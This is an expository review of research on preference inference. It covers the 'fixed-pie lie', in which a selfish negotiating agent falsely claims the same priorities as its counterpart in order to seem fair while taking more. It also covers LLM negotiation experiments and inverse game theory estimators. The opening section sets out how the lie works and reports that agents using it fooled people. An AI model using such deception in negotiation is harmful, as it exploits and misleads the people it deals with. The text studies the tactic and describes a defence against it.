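Gratch, Nazari and Johnson, in *The Misrepresentation Game*, worked out how a purely selfish person or program should lie while appearing fair. They assumed the victim is honest and accepts only deals that seem equal and efficient. In their main example, a man and a woman divide three apples and three oranges. Each piece of fruit is worth $5 to him. To her, each apple is worth $10 and the oranges are worth nothing.

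| | He gets | She gets | Worth to him | Worth to her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She is honest | 3 oranges and 1 apple | 2 apples | $20 | $20 |
| She claims to like all fruit equally | 3 oranges | 3 apples | $15 | $30 |

He thinks the second deal is fair because, by her account, it gives each of them half of a $30 basket. Gratch and colleagues call claiming to have exactly the same priorities as the other person the fixed-pie lie. It is easy to believe because people tend to assume this anyway.

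This is the best possible lie when each side ranks the issues and gets a utility that depends on the ranks, every issue is the same size, and the liar knows the victim's ranking. Gratch and colleagues checked all 14,400 combinations of rankings for five issues and found that the lie never did worse than honesty. When the issues could be split in any proportion, it did better in every case except when the two sides really had the same priorities.

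The liar can gain less than the victim loses. If two negotiators weight the five issues from 1 to 5 in exactly opposite orders, each would get 10.5 out of 15 points when both are honest. If one lies, the liar gets 12.75 and the victim 7.5.

A lying agent that doesn't yet know its victim's priorities has to ask about them, and people expect some information in return. The simplest approach is to echo every answer, so if the victim prefers apples to oranges, the agent claims the same preference. In a simulation with five issues and up to ten questions, echoing did better than honesty when the agent asked very few questions or enough to learn the full ranking, but worse at some numbers in between. Echoing also commits the agent to lying from the first answer, before it knows whether lying will help.

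To see whether people would fall for it, Gratch and colleagues showed 75 people recruited online a conversation about dividing a basket of fruit, and asked them to imagine that they were one of the negotiators. The final offer was always the same. Only the partner's statements about their own preferences differed:

| Partner's statements | Accepted the offer | Fairness of the offer (out of 5) | Trust in the partner (out of 5) |
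|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-pie lie | 88% | 3.73 | 3.15 |
| Honest | 58% | 2.81 | 3.04 |
| None | 56% | 3.04 | 3.19 |

People punished the honest partner because they could see there was more to share and the partner was keeping most of it. An honest negotiator who wanted a deal would normally make a better offer, so this doesn't mean that honesty loses in general. The groups were also small, about 25 people each, and nobody actually negotiated or stood to lose anything.

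Nazari, Lucas and Gratch (2017) dealt with some of these limits in *Fixed-pie Lie in Action*, where people negotiated with an agent on an online platform. When the agent lied, it won more points and still appeared fair and honest. In a second study, they tested how far such an agent could push. It gained a lot in the short term but left people unhappy and unsatisfied, which would matter to a company that wants repeat customers.

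People also use the tactic on each other. In *Predictive Models of Malicious Behavior in Human Negotiations*, Nazari and Gratch compared the theory with a large collection of face-to-face negotiations and confirmed that it describes how dishonest people win while seeming fair. The liars also showed signs that a program could use to detect them.

Developers can't rely on professional rules to keep agents from lying in this way. Gratch and colleagues note that the American Bar Association forbids lawyers to misrepresent facts, but doesn't count statements about price or value in a negotiation as facts. Other writers consider such lies unethical even when they are legal, because they harm the other side.

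The victim can defend himself simply by proposing the reverse of the suggested deal. In the fruit example, the man could offer to take all the apples and leave the woman all the oranges. That is still worth $15 to him, and by her own account it should be worth as much to her as the deal she proposed. She must then either accept three oranges that she doesn't want or admit that she prefers apples.

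## What language models infer about a counterpart and how they use it

A language model that negotiates for someone can misjudge what the counterpart wants, or it can judge correctly and still make poor offers. The final deal doesn't show which happened. In the sports facility negotiation, for example, Konishi and colleagues found that a language model guessed the counterpart's preferences fairly accurately, but the parties that relied on its guesses often failed to agree.

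Several experiments from 2026 measure a model's beliefs about its counterpart separately from the deals it reaches. "Belief" here means what the model writes about the counterpart, either in its reasoning or in answer to a question. This may differ from what determines its offers.

### A car sale with ten terms

In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Qwen3-235B negotiate the sale of a car. The ten terms included the price, delivery date, warranty and trade-in allowance for the buyer's old car. Each side had an additive utility with randomly drawn weights. The buyer always wanted a lower price and the seller a higher one, but on terms such as the interior they could want the same option or different ones.

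Cosentino and colleagues ran 100 negotiations in each of four conditions, in which neither agent, only the buyer, only the seller or both agents received a list of the counterpart's preferences. The list sorted the preferences into critical, important and flexible, and the prompt explained how to exploit it, for instance by demanding something in return for whatever the counterpart needed most.

Another language model read each agent's written reasoning and extracted its beliefs about the counterpart, such as "the seller wants a higher price". A belief counted as correct if it named one of the counterpart's five most important terms and got the direction right. Informed buyers' accuracy passed roughly 0.7 by the middle of the negotiation, while sellers' accuracy rose more slowly. Some of this accuracy is recall, because the informed agents had the answers listed in their prompts. Agents without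 this list also did better than chance, so they inferred something from the conversation.

The table shows the results on a scale where 0 is as good as walking away and 1 is a side's ideal deal:

| Who had a list | Buyer's utility | Seller's utility | Joint welfare | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 1.096 | 13% |
| Only the buyer | 0.666 | 0.440 | 1.106 | 12% |
| Only the seller | 0.719 | 0.402 | 1.120 | 22% |
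| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 1.148 | 14% |

Joint welfare rose by about 5% when both sides had lists, but the gains went to the buyer. A seller who knew what the buyer wanted ended up with less than one who didn't. The seller's loss of 0.044 could be chance, though the buyer's gain of 0.069 probably isn't. The averages appear to cover only completed deals. If a failed negotiation counts as 0 for both sides, joint welfare falls from about 0.95 with no lists to 0.87 when only the seller has one.

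Cosentino and colleagues repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-R1. Informing only the seller again helped the buyer, by 0.070, and hurt the seller by 0.016. Informing only the buyer helped the seller slightly.

### Concessions without anything in return

Cosentino and colleagues investigated why the lists didn't help the agents that had them by comparing each offer with the same agent's previous one. They measured how far the offer had moved towards the agent's estimate of the counterpart's preferences, and how far it had moved towards the agent's own goals on its highest-priority terms.

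Suppose a seller cares most about a high price and a low trade-in allowance, and believes the buyer wants a lower price. Both terms are on a scale from 0 to 1. If the seller cuts the price by 0.1, it concedes 0.1, and its average gain on its two priorities is −0.1/2 = −0.05. If the same offer also cuts the trade-in allowance by 0.3, the average gain is (−0.1 + 0.3)/2 = 0.1, so the seller has traded a concession for something it values more.

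The agents rarely made exchanges of this kind. When they conceded something, their own gain was typically near zero or negative, and it tended to be lowest when they alone had a list of the other side's priorities. Qwen sellers generally moved towards what they thought the buyer wanted, whereas Qwen buyers resisted what they thought the seller wanted. DeepSeek agents were accommodating in both roles. An accommodating seller uses a list of the buyer's priorities to choose what to concede.

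The measure is somewhat harsh because it covers only an agent's own offers and misses what the counterpart concedes in reply. But the final deals show the same pattern. When the two sides wanted different options for the vehicle model, interior, warranty or service package, the buyer got its choice in 63–91% of cases. Sellers who conceded on the vehicle model or interior got practically the same price, within $1,000 on average, as sellers who got their choice.

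The prompts may have encouraged this. They said that reaching a deal was important and that any deal above the walk-away point was better than none. The walk-away point was the worst possible contract, so an agent that followed these instructions had little reason to hold out for better terms.

Final prices depended much more on the first price either side named than on how much the two sides cared about price. In *The Illusion of Rationality*, Ríos, Manrique and colleagues (2025) found the same effect in haggling over a single item. The correlation between the first proposal and the final price was about 0.78 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 0.91 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Sellers often opened at 50 whether the item was worth 20 or 40 to them, so the opening price largely determined the final price but was a poor guide to what the seller needed.

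Cosentino and colleagues then tried to improve the trades by requiring each agent to write down, before every offer, one thing to give, one thing to ask for and a package that combined them. When both sides had lists, this template raised the share of failed negotiations from 13% to 20% and brought the deals no closer to Pareto efficiency. The lists themselves had cut the average distance to the nearest efficient deal from 0.084 to 0.053. So the agents did use the lists to find better deals, but the side that had a list didn't reliably benefit.

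The template failed because it organises only a single message, while a good trade over several terms usually takes a series of offers that build on each other. In one exchange, the buyer offered a 15% down payment in return for a $7,000 trade-in allowance. The seller answered by offering free accessories in return for a trade-in allowance of only $5,000. Each proposal makes sense separately, but the seller's lowered the allowance, which was the one thing the buyer had asked for.

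### Students against GPT-5

Stronger models with more support do better. In *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), business school students negotiated with GPT-5 at the end of a negotiation course. GPT-5 had one extra module to track what the counterpart seemed to want and another to plan each round. In 40 negotiations over the terms of a job, the students got 53.8% of the joint gain and GPT-5 got 46.2%. This difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.27), but 40 negotiations are too few to rule out a modest advantage for the students, who had just been coached on this type of task. When the only issue was the price of a property, GPT-5 got 60.3% of the joint gain.

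These percentages describe how the two sides divided the gain, and a pair can divide a poor deal evenly. In a similar job negotiation, Zhu and colleagues measured how much of the largest possible joint gain each pair achieved:

| Pair | Without the modules | With the modules |
|---|---|---|
| Two GPT-5 agents | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| Two Claude Opus 4.5 agents | 80.0% | 90.3% |
| Two students | 87.4% | – |

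The modules helped Claude Opus 4.5 much more than the give-and-ask template helped Qwen. One likely reason is that the modules supply a running record of the counterpart's preferences and a plan for the round, while the template prompts only for the next trade. The models and tasks also differed, so the comparison is rough.

How the two sides divide a gain can also depend on bargaining habits that have little to do with what either side knows. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts in which only the buyer knew whether demand was high or low. The agents reached a deal 98.9% of the time and achieved 95.4% of the possible joint gain, but they took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 for ideally rational negotiators. The buyer's average share of the gain was 40% when both agents were OpenAI models, 50% with Google's and 70% with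 Alibaba's. The buyers had the same private information in every case, so a lopsided deal is weak evidence that one side understood the other better.

### Newer models

Two later studies of more recent models qualify the result from the car sale. *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces TERMS-Bench, a test in which a model haggles over one price with a simulated counterpart. The counterpart has a hidden price limit, level of urgency and negotiating stance, and the model reports its beliefs about all three as the talks go on.

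Among the 13 models, Grok 4.20 had the most accurate beliefs but ranked ninth in the share of the available gain it won, with 60%. Claude Opus 4.6 ranked first with 69%. No leading model's beliefs improved over ten rounds, and some got worse.

Zhang and colleagues then repeated negotiations while giving the model extra information. In one version, it received the exact probabilities that a perfect Bayesian observer would have calculated from the conversation so far. In another, it received the truth about the counterpart. Giving Claude Opus 4.7 the probabilities closed only 1% of the gap between its normal results and those of a near-optimal strategy, whereas giving it the truth closed the whole gap. GPT-4o-mini, a much weaker model, gained little from either.

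Claude Opus 4.7 could therefore act on a definite fact but hardly benefited from a better estimate. The sellers in the car sale gained nothing even from definite facts, but their task was harder. A negotiator who knows the other side's price limit knows roughly what to ask for, while one who knows its priorities over ten terms still has to search for a good combination.

In *Who Should Know What?* (November 2026), Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues tested ten models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. Two copies of a model traded two resources, X and Y. Each agent knew its own values. It also knew either which resource the counterpart preferred, exactly what each unit was worth to the counterpart, or neither.

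In one market, two Claude Sonnet 5 agents with no preference information swapped one unit of X for one of Y and achieved half of the largest possible joint gain. With the preference rankings, they swapped two for two and achieved the full gain. With exact values, the first agent gave only one X for two Y. This was better for the first agent, but the X it kept would have been worth more to the other agent, so the joint gain fell to 75% of the maximum.

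That market was not typical of Claude Sonnet 5, which usually did better with exact values. The effect differed between models:

| Model | Joint gain with rankings | Joint gain with exact values |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 97.7% | 90.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 97.2% | 88.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.1% | 85.6% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 68.9% | 79.0% |

GPT-6 Sol found nearly the best trades from the rankings alone, so exact values mostly helped it claim more for itself. Erdogan and colleagues counted counteroffers that raised the proposer's gain but reduced the joint gain. In markets where the second agent could gain the most from these counteroffers, GPT-6 Sol made 1.50 per negotiation with exact values and 0.63 with rankings. The second agent's gain rose by 11.1 percentage points and the first agent's fell by 22.5.

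This is almost the reverse of the car sale, where informed sellers gave too much away. The results for Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-R1 don't show that language models in general are unable to use knowledge of a counterpart to their advantage.

Erdogan and colleagues also compared the best offer that either agent made with the deal they reached. When two Grok 4.7 agents haggled over a price in up to six messages, exact information raised the best offer's balance score from 0.79 to 0.97, where 1 is an equal split. But the score of the final outcome fell from 0.71 to 0.17, even though the agents now always agreed. A seller that spoke first took 98.7% of the gain on average.

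Detailed information was more useful when good trades were harder to find. With ten resources instead of two, exact values improved the best offer for all ten models and the final result for nine. GPT-5.1 rose from 63.8% to 80.4% of the possible joint gain. A language model acting as a neutral go-between, as in *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026), can use such information without giving the negotiators a chance to exploit it.

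### Do models start out expecting opposed interests?

No published study seems to have measured whether language models begin a negotiation with the fixed-pie assumption. Thompson and Hastie asked people for their beliefs before they negotiated, but in experiments on language models, researchers have mostly told the agents about the counterpart or asked for their beliefs after the negotiation had begun.

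*Mind or Message?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test, a set of 160 negotiations over five issues with five options each. On one issue, both sides wanted the same option. The agents reached a deal in 96.2% of the negotiations, but 76.6% of the deals did not include that option. Afterwards, a model that read the transcript from one negotiator's position recognised the shared interest only 36.9% of the time.

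These results look like the human error of expecting conflict where there is none, but an agent with no view of the counterpart's interests could also produce them. Li and colleagues calculated that if the two sides picked at random from all the deals both would accept, they would miss the shared favourite about 75% of the time, about as often as the agents did.

Poor deals can have other causes. An agent may know what the counterpart wants but plan its offers badly, like the sellers in the car sale. It may stay close to the first proposal, or accept the first tolerable package because its instructions stress agreement. Different behaviour can also produce similar results. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026), people and language models made similar total gains in the same games but used different trading strategies.

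The 36.9% figure is better evidence because it concerns beliefs directly. But the reader had to list the issues on which it thought the two sides agreed, so leaving one out could mean either that it expected a conflict or that it was unsure. The question came after the negotiation, so the answer doesn't show what the agents assumed at the start. Also, a single model answered all the questions.

Li and colleagues found that the language model reading the transcripts projected its own priorities onto the negotiator it was judging. They showed it the same transcripts twice and changed only the table of points that set its own priorities. It correctly named the negotiator's top priority 66.6% of the time when their priorities matched and 51.6% when they were reversed.

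Complete projection would amount to the opposite model in a negotiation like the one over A and B. But the reader projected only partially, and its own points barely changed how often it recognised the shared interest (34.1% and 35.3%). Misjudging priorities and missing a shared preference may be separate errors, as in Thompson's experiments on people.

A researcher could test directly whether a model assumes opposed interests by asking it Thompson and Hastie's questions about the counterpart's payoffs before the first message, then repeating them with different payoffs for the model itself. If the model makes this assumption, the payoffs it attributes to the counterpart would be the reverse of its own each time, even on issues where nothing in the description suggests a conflict. To find out whether the assumption affects deals, the researcher could correct it for half of the agents and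 compare the deals the two groups reach.

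## Inferring payoffs from observed play, with and without the zero-sum assumption

Negotiators reveal their preferences through offers and statements, but in many other dealings the parties only act, as when two shops set their prices or two drivers reach a junction at the same moment. Researchers use inverse game theory to estimate the parties' payoffs from such behaviour. A payoff is the utility a player gets from a particular combination of everybody's actions.

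In a game, the value of an action depends on what the other players do. A goalkeeper may usually dive left because opponents usually shoot left. Researchers therefore replace the behavioural model of a single person with the assumption that the players have reached an equilibrium, in which each player's behaviour makes sense given everybody else's.

### Two kinds of equilibrium

In a Nash equilibrium, no player can do better by changing only their own policy. Write x and y for the two players' policies, each a list of probabilities for the available actions, and u₁ and u₂ for their average payoffs. Then

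u₁(x, y) ≥ u₁(x′, y) for every other policy x′

u₂(x, y) ≥ u₂(x, y′) for every other policy y′

A player who mixes several actions in a Nash equilibrium must find them equally good, since otherwise they would gain by dropping the worse ones.

A quantal response equilibrium allows for mistakes. It extends Boltzmann rationality to games, so each player chooses better actions more often:

P(a) = exp(β × average payoff of a) / Σ exp(β × average payoff of a′)

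The average is over the other player's actual behaviour, including mistakes. The formula has to hold for both players at once, because each player's probabilities affect the other's average payoffs. As β grows, their behaviour approaches a Nash equilibrium.

### Matching pennies or coordination

Suppose that Ann and Ben each show one side of a coin, again and again, and an observer finds that each of them shows heads half the time. They could be playing either of two games:

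| Coins | Ann's payoff in both games | Ben's payoff in matching pennies | Ben's payoff in the coordination game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same side | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Different sides | −1 | 1 | −1 |

Ann's and Ben's interests are exactly opposed in matching pennies and identical in the coordination game. In either game, if Ben shows heads half the time, Ann gets 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0 on average from heads and the same from tails, so she can't gain by changing her policy. The same is true for Ben if Ann shows heads half the time. Both players showing heads half the time is therefore a Nash equilibrium of both games. It is also a quantal response equilibrium of both for any β, because equally good actions get equal probabilities.

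An observer who knew that the game was zero-sum still couldn't tell who wants the coins to match. If Ann wanted them to differ and Ben wanted them to match, the averages would still be 0. A game in which every payoff is zero also fits, and *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games* (Barbara, Poiani and colleagues, 2026) points out that such a game fits any behaviour.

Continued random play rules out shared interests only if we assume that people with shared interests would settle on a convention, such as always choosing heads, which would give them both 1 every time. That assumption is reasonable for friends, but strangers who can't talk to each other may never find a convention.

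Four kinds of further data would help to separate the games:

- **The joint record.** Suppose both coins show heads in 45% of rounds and tails in another 45%. Each player still shows heads half the time, but the coins match in 90% of rounds.
- **The order of moves.** If each player responds to the other's last move, Ben copies Ann in the coordination game and does the opposite in matching pennies.
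- **Communication.** If Ben announces "heads" before a round, Ann has good reason to believe him in the coordination game and none in matching pennies.
- **Changed payoffs.** An experimenter can pay Ann a bonus for one outcome and watch what Ben does.

To use the joint record, the observer needs the idea of a correlated equilibrium. The players may receive signals, as drivers do from a traffic light, and neither can gain by ignoring their own. In matching pennies, Ann will show heads only if Ben is then at least as likely to show heads as tails, and Ben wants the reverse. Writing HT for "Ann heads, Ben tails", the conditions form a circle:

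P(HH) ≥ P(HT) ≥ P(TT) ≥ P(TH) ≥ P(HH)

All four probabilities must therefore be a quarter, so a 90% match rate rules out matching pennies. The coordination game allows many more distributions of play. *Inverse Learning in 2×2 Games* (Aguirre Salazar, Moatemri and Tatarenko, 2026) builds an estimator on the fact that every correlated equilibrium of such a game is a mixture of five basic patterns. For Ann and Ben, these are always both heads, always both tails, all four combinations with probability a quarter each, and two patterns in which one of the mismatches never occurs and the other three combinations have probability a third each.

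Aguirre Salazar and colleagues also study players who respond noisily to each other's last move, and fit the long-run frequencies of joint actions. These frequencies wouldn't distinguish the coordination game from matching pennies, because with such players all four combinations of actions are equally common in both. The sequence of moves would distinguish them, because with a rationality parameter of 1, a match follows a match 79% of the time in the coordination game and 21% in matching pennies.

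For the bonus, suppose the experimenter pays Ann an extra 2 whenever both coins show heads, and β is 0.5:

| Game | Ann shows heads | Ben shows heads |
|---|---|---|
| Either game without the bonus | 50% | 50% |
| Matching pennies with the bonus | 59% | 45.5% |
| Coordination game with the bonus | 68% | 59% |

Ben's payoffs haven't changed, so he is only reacting to Ann's new preference for heads, and an observer can tell from the direction of his reaction whether he wants to match her. An observer who assumed exact Nash equilibrium could miss this. In the equilibrium where both players still mix, Ben shows heads a third of the time whether he wants to match Ann or mismatch her, because that frequency makes Ann indifferent between heads and tails.

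### Why researchers assume a zero-sum game

The zero-sum assumption leaves one payoff matrix to estimate instead of two. If each player has ten actions, that means 100 unknown numbers instead of 200, and the behaviour of both players provides evidence about the same 100.

The zero-sum assumption also guarantees that there is only one quantal response equilibrium. The coordination game with β = 2 has three, in which both players show heads 50%, 98% or 2% of the time. Someone who fits payoffs to behaviour in such a game has to guess which equilibrium the players are in.

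Other games can have a unique equilibrium too. *Inverse Matrix Games with Unique Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Yu, Salfity and colleagues, 2022) gives a condition on the players' costs that ensures it. Zero-sum games always meet this condition, but the coordination game doesn't. Yu and colleagues mainly wanted to design tolls and subsidies that would make people avoid collisions or share resources fairly, so they could choose payoffs that met the condition. Someone studying an existing game can't choose its payoffs, and Yu and colleagues note that payoffs that don't meet the condition can produce the same behaviour.

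The zero-sum assumption is doubtful in some applications. In *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games*, Liao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) develop a method for inferring payoffs in zero-sum games and suggest using it to audit pricing algorithms. They mention evidence that such algorithms can learn to keep prices above the competitive level without explicit agreement. These higher prices benefit both firms at their customers' expense, which a zero-sum game between the firms cannot represent.

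### Recovering a single payoff matrix

Liao and colleagues assume that the players are in a quantal response equilibrium and that the observer knows β. The method first counts how often each player takes each action. Dividing the equilibrium formula for one action by the formula for another then gives

average payoff of a − average payoff of action 1 = ln(P(a) / P(action 1)) / β

Each player has one such equation for every action except the first. If the players have m and n actions, there are m + n − 2 equations, or 18 when each has ten actions. That is far too few to determine the 100 unknown payoffs, so Liao and colleagues assume that each payoff is a weighted sum of d known features. They prove that the data determine the weights if and only if d of the equations are independent, a requirement they call the rank condition.

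Ann and Ben's game fails this condition. It has a single feature, whether the coins match, so there is only one weight to find. There are two equations, but both reduce to 0 times the weight equals 0, so any weight fits. Liao and colleagues suggest that an observer could pick the smallest weight when many fit. Here the smallest is zero, so the observer would conclude that neither player cares about the result.

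When the rank condition holds, the error shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, so halving it takes about four times as much data. In a simulated game with two weights, the estimates converged to the true values as the sample grew from 1,000 to 1,000,000 rounds. Another game had six weights and ten equations, but the equations didn't determine the weights. The estimated payoffs stayed wrong however much data the method used, although its predictions of behaviour became more accurate.

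Liao and colleagues extended the method to games with several steps, where it must also estimate how actions change the situation. In a six-step game, using ten times as much data reduced the error in predicted behaviour by 66%, about what the theory implies. The error in the estimated rewards fell by only 41%, and very little of that reduction came from the final doubling of the data.

The method must be given β because, as with a single person, doubling β and halving all the payoffs leaves behaviour unchanged. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed, 2025) extends an earlier version of the method to estimate the players' rationality as well, in the form of the temperature, 1/β. The extended method solves the same equations for the ratio of the weights to the temperature, then rescales the result so that the weights have a known overall size.

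This requires the rank condition, and the players must not choose all their actions equally often. If they do, as in half-and-half play, every logarithm in the equations is zero and there is nothing to rescale, whatever features the observer uses.

Virk and colleagues compared the two methods on simulated games with ten actions per player, five weights and 10,000 rounds. The true temperature was 2 and the true weights had an overall size of 1.

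| Assumed temperature | Average error in the weights |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 (correct) | 0.14 |
| 4 | 1.04 |
| None, but the correct overall size of the weights | 0.12 |

The large errors are almost entirely errors of scale. Assuming a temperature of 1 halves every weight, which alone gives an error of 0.5, and assuming 4 doubles them, which gives an error of 1. Virk and colleagues' method avoids both errors, but someone must assume the size of the weights instead of the temperature. If that size is wrong, the estimated temperature is wrong by the same factor, though the weights keep the right proportions, which is enough for many purposes.

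Both methods give the two players the same β. In a zero-sum game the players also have the same amount at stake, so if Ben is more careless than Ann, the model can fit the difference only through the payoffs.

### What a zero-sum estimate says about a game that isn't

Suppose an observer records Ann and Ben in the coordination game with the bonus, where she shows heads 68% of the time and he does so 59% of the time. The observer knows that β is 0.5 but wrongly assumes that the game is zero-sum. Using the equations, the observer still correctly infers that heads is better than tails by 1.55 for Ann and by 0.74 for Ben.

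Under the zero-sum assumption, if heads is worth 0.74 more to Ben, his showing heads must lower Ann's payoff by 0.74 on average. In reality it raises her payoff by 2.1. Collecting more data or choosing a different zero-sum matrix wouldn't correct this, because every zero-sum matrix that reproduces Ben's behaviour implies the same loss for Ann.

Nor would a poor fit warn the observer. Take any record in which both players use all their actions, and set

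Ann's payoff = (ln P(Ann's action) − ln P(Ben's action)) / β

with Ben's payoff as the negative of hers. The terms for the other player's action cancel when a player compares their own options, so this zero-sum game reproduces both players' frequencies exactly. It is a two-player version of the trick in Rawat and Rust's survey, where an observer sets each reward to the logarithm of an action's probability.

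The error matters once someone acts on the estimate. If Ann and Ben agreed always to show heads, her average payoff would rise from about 0.9 to 3 and his from about 0.1 to 1. An adviser using a zero-sum model would say that no agreement could help both. A negotiator using the opposite model would reach the same conclusion, but would at least start from correct knowledge of one side's utility.

Restricting the payoffs to a few features makes it possible for the data to contradict the zero-sum assumption. If each player has ten actions and the payoffs depend on five feature weights, there are 18 equations for 5 unknowns, and there may be no weights that satisfy them all. In that case, the observer still couldn't be sure whether the zero-sum assumption or the choice of features was wrong. The simulations reported by Liao and colleagues and by Virk and colleagues don't show how well such a check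 would work, because the simulated games were zero-sum.

An easier check is to look in the joint record for correlation between the players' actions before estimating anything. Both methods count each player's actions separately and assume that the players choose independently, so they would not distinguish a pair whose coins match 90% of the time from a pair whose coins match 50% of the time.

### Estimating both players' payoffs

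Barbara and colleagues drop the zero-sum assumption and estimate the feasible set (all the payoffs that fit the observed behaviour) rather than choosing one answer. Researchers had already done this for the reward functions of a single person. For games, the procedure counts how often each player takes each action and returns every pair of payoff matrices for which those frequencies would be a Nash equilibrium.

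For Ann and Ben, the set covers eight payoffs, four for each player. Half-and-half play requires only that heads and tails be equally good for Ann and equally good for Ben. These two equations leave six numbers free. If the game is zero-sum, Ben's payoffs are the negatives of Ann's, and only two numbers remain free, the values to Ann of a match and of a mismatch. The zero-sum assumption therefore excludes most of the possibilities, including the coordination game, but does not determine which player wants to match.

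An analyst can add such assumptions later if there is evidence for them, such as knowledge from other sources that the game is symmetric. However, Barbara and colleagues warn that selecting the zero-sum payoffs from an estimated set doesn't reliably give a good estimate of the zero-sum payoffs in the true set, so they analyse the two problems separately.

The procedure needs more data when players take some actions only rarely. If Ann has two options and always takes the second, we can conclude only that the second is at least as good for her as the first. But if she takes the first once in 10,000 rounds, an exact equilibrium requires the two to be equally good. An observer who watches 1,000 rounds has a 90% chance of never seeing the rare action. Barbara and colleagues prove that no method can handle such cases in general, and that the observer must assume a minimum probability for every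 action a player uses.

If the players are only roughly in equilibrium, so that each could gain up to α by changing policy, the problem becomes solvable without that minimum. The number of observations required grows in proportion to

(n + ln(1/δ)) / (ε² × α)

where n is the number of actions per player, ε is the acceptable error in the payoffs and δ is the acceptable risk of a larger error. Halving ε takes four times as many rounds, and halving α takes twice as many. Barbara and colleagues show that their procedure achieves this rate when ε is small and that no method can do better.

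The amount of data needed grows in the same way for zero-sum games as for general ones, and the same holds for exact equilibria. Assuming a zero-sum game narrows the set of possible payoffs but doesn't fundamentally reduce the data needed. In both cases, the players' policies must stay fixed while the data is collected, which is unlikely when people are still learning a game.

When a single answer is enough, Goktas, Greenwald and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Inverse Multiagent Learning*, can find one efficiently for a large class of games, whether or not the players' interests are opposed. They search for payoff parameters that minimise the players' total regret:

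minimum over parameters of the maximum over deviations of Σ (player's payoff from deviating − player's payoff from the observed policy)

Like Syed and Schapire's apprenticeship learning method, the algorithm is set up as a game against an imaginary adversary. One side adjusts the parameters to make the observed behaviour look sensible, and the other searches for policy changes that would have earned the players more.

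The algorithm needs a payoff formula with some unknown parameters and a way to calculate each player's payoff for any candidate values of those parameters. For games with many steps, it needs a simulator that also shows how the results change when the parameters change slightly. If the observer has only samples of play, the algorithm must find the equilibrium as well as the parameters, and Goktas and colleagues can then guarantee only a solution that small adjustments wouldn't improve.

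They don't claim to recover the true parameters, which is generally impossible. Whatever a match is worth to Ann or Ben, neither can gain by deviating, so the total regret is zero from the start and the algorithm would return its initial values.

Predictions can still be useful. Goktas and colleagues used the method to forecast prices in Spanish electricity markets more accurately than ARIMA, a standard statistical technique. But good forecasts don't show that a method has found what the power companies want. Feik, Pinson and Paccagnan (2026) note in *Suboptimality Loss for Inverse Learning from Imperfect Equilibria* that a method can predict perfectly with the wrong parameters.

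Feik and colleagues minimise the same total regret, averaged over many observations, because real behaviour is rarely an exact equilibrium. An older approach, which tries to make each observation satisfy the conditions for an equilibrium as nearly as possible, can produce degenerate estimates when the data are noisy. In a simulation of 20 firms selling in seven markets, the new method remained accurate. These firms' interests are not exactly opposed, since they could all earn more by producing less.

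The simulated firms also faced demand that varied in ways the observer could see. Like the bonus in Ann and Ben's game, this variation shows how the players respond when conditions change. However, the observer had to know the form of the profit function, including how price depends on total output and how costs rise with production. The scale of the payoffs remained unknown, so Feik and colleagues fixed it by convention, for example by requiring the parameters to sum to one. This also excludes the answer in which every payoff is zero.

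## Methods that leave the structure of preferences open

Some methods drop an assumption about how people choose, what form their preferences take or how two parties' interests relate. The no-free-lunch theorem implies that no method can drop all such assumptions and still infer what someone wants. One way to find the assumption that remains is to apply the method to a colleague who drinks tea every morning. If the method can rule out that she prefers coffee and always acts against her own wishes, it must assume she has some competence at getting what she wants.

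### Keeping every reward function that fits

An observer who can't tell which of many reward functions is right can keep the whole feasible set, as Barbara and colleagues do for the payoffs of a game. Earlier methods of this kind needed at least one demonstrator who acts optimally. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, do without one. For each demonstrator, the observer declares a limit ε on how much reward that person might be missing, and keeps every reward function R for which

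best possible total under R − demonstrator's total under R ≤ ε

If several demonstrators share one reward function, the observer keeps only the candidates that pass for all of them.

Suppose the rewards for tea and coffee add up to 1 and the colleague always drinks tea. With a limit of 0.1, coffee can be worth at most 0.1 more than tea, so tea is worth between 0.45 and 1. A second colleague with the same preferences always drinks coffee out of habit, and the observer gives him a limit of 0.3. Tea can then be worth at most 0.65, so the range narrows to between 0.45 and 0.65 even though the second colleague is a poor demonstrator.

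The limits have to be right, though. If tea is really worth 0.8 to both colleagues, the coffee drinker loses 0.6 in reward every day, so his limit of 0.3 excludes the true reward function. If he actually prefers coffee, the two have no common reward function. With limits of 1, every candidate passes, including the strongest possible preference for coffee. The declared limits are still an assumption about rationality, even though Kim and colleagues call their approach model-free because it doesn't assign probabilities to people's mistakes.

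Kim and colleagues prove that demonstrators can reveal which reward functions make the best policy optimal even if none of them comes close to that policy. Between them, they must cover enough situations, and the declared limits must be nearly exact. The researchers tested this on a grid with 20 portals, using simulated demonstrators who each knew how to use only some of them. The error is the amount by which the truly best behaviour falls short under the learned reward function, so 0 is ideal:

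| What the demonstrators knew | Method | Error with 1 demonstrator | Error with 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each knew one more portal than the last | Feasible set | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Each knew one more portal than the last | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| Each knew one different portal | Feasible set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| Each knew one different portal | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

The maximum entropy method learned little from the second group because it gives high rewards to whatever demonstrators do often, including their common mistakes. In a test on a small language model, five demonstrators each knew one of five arithmetic tools and called the other four incorrectly. The new method scored a correct answer above a nearly correct one 70% of the time, compared with 32% for maximum entropy.

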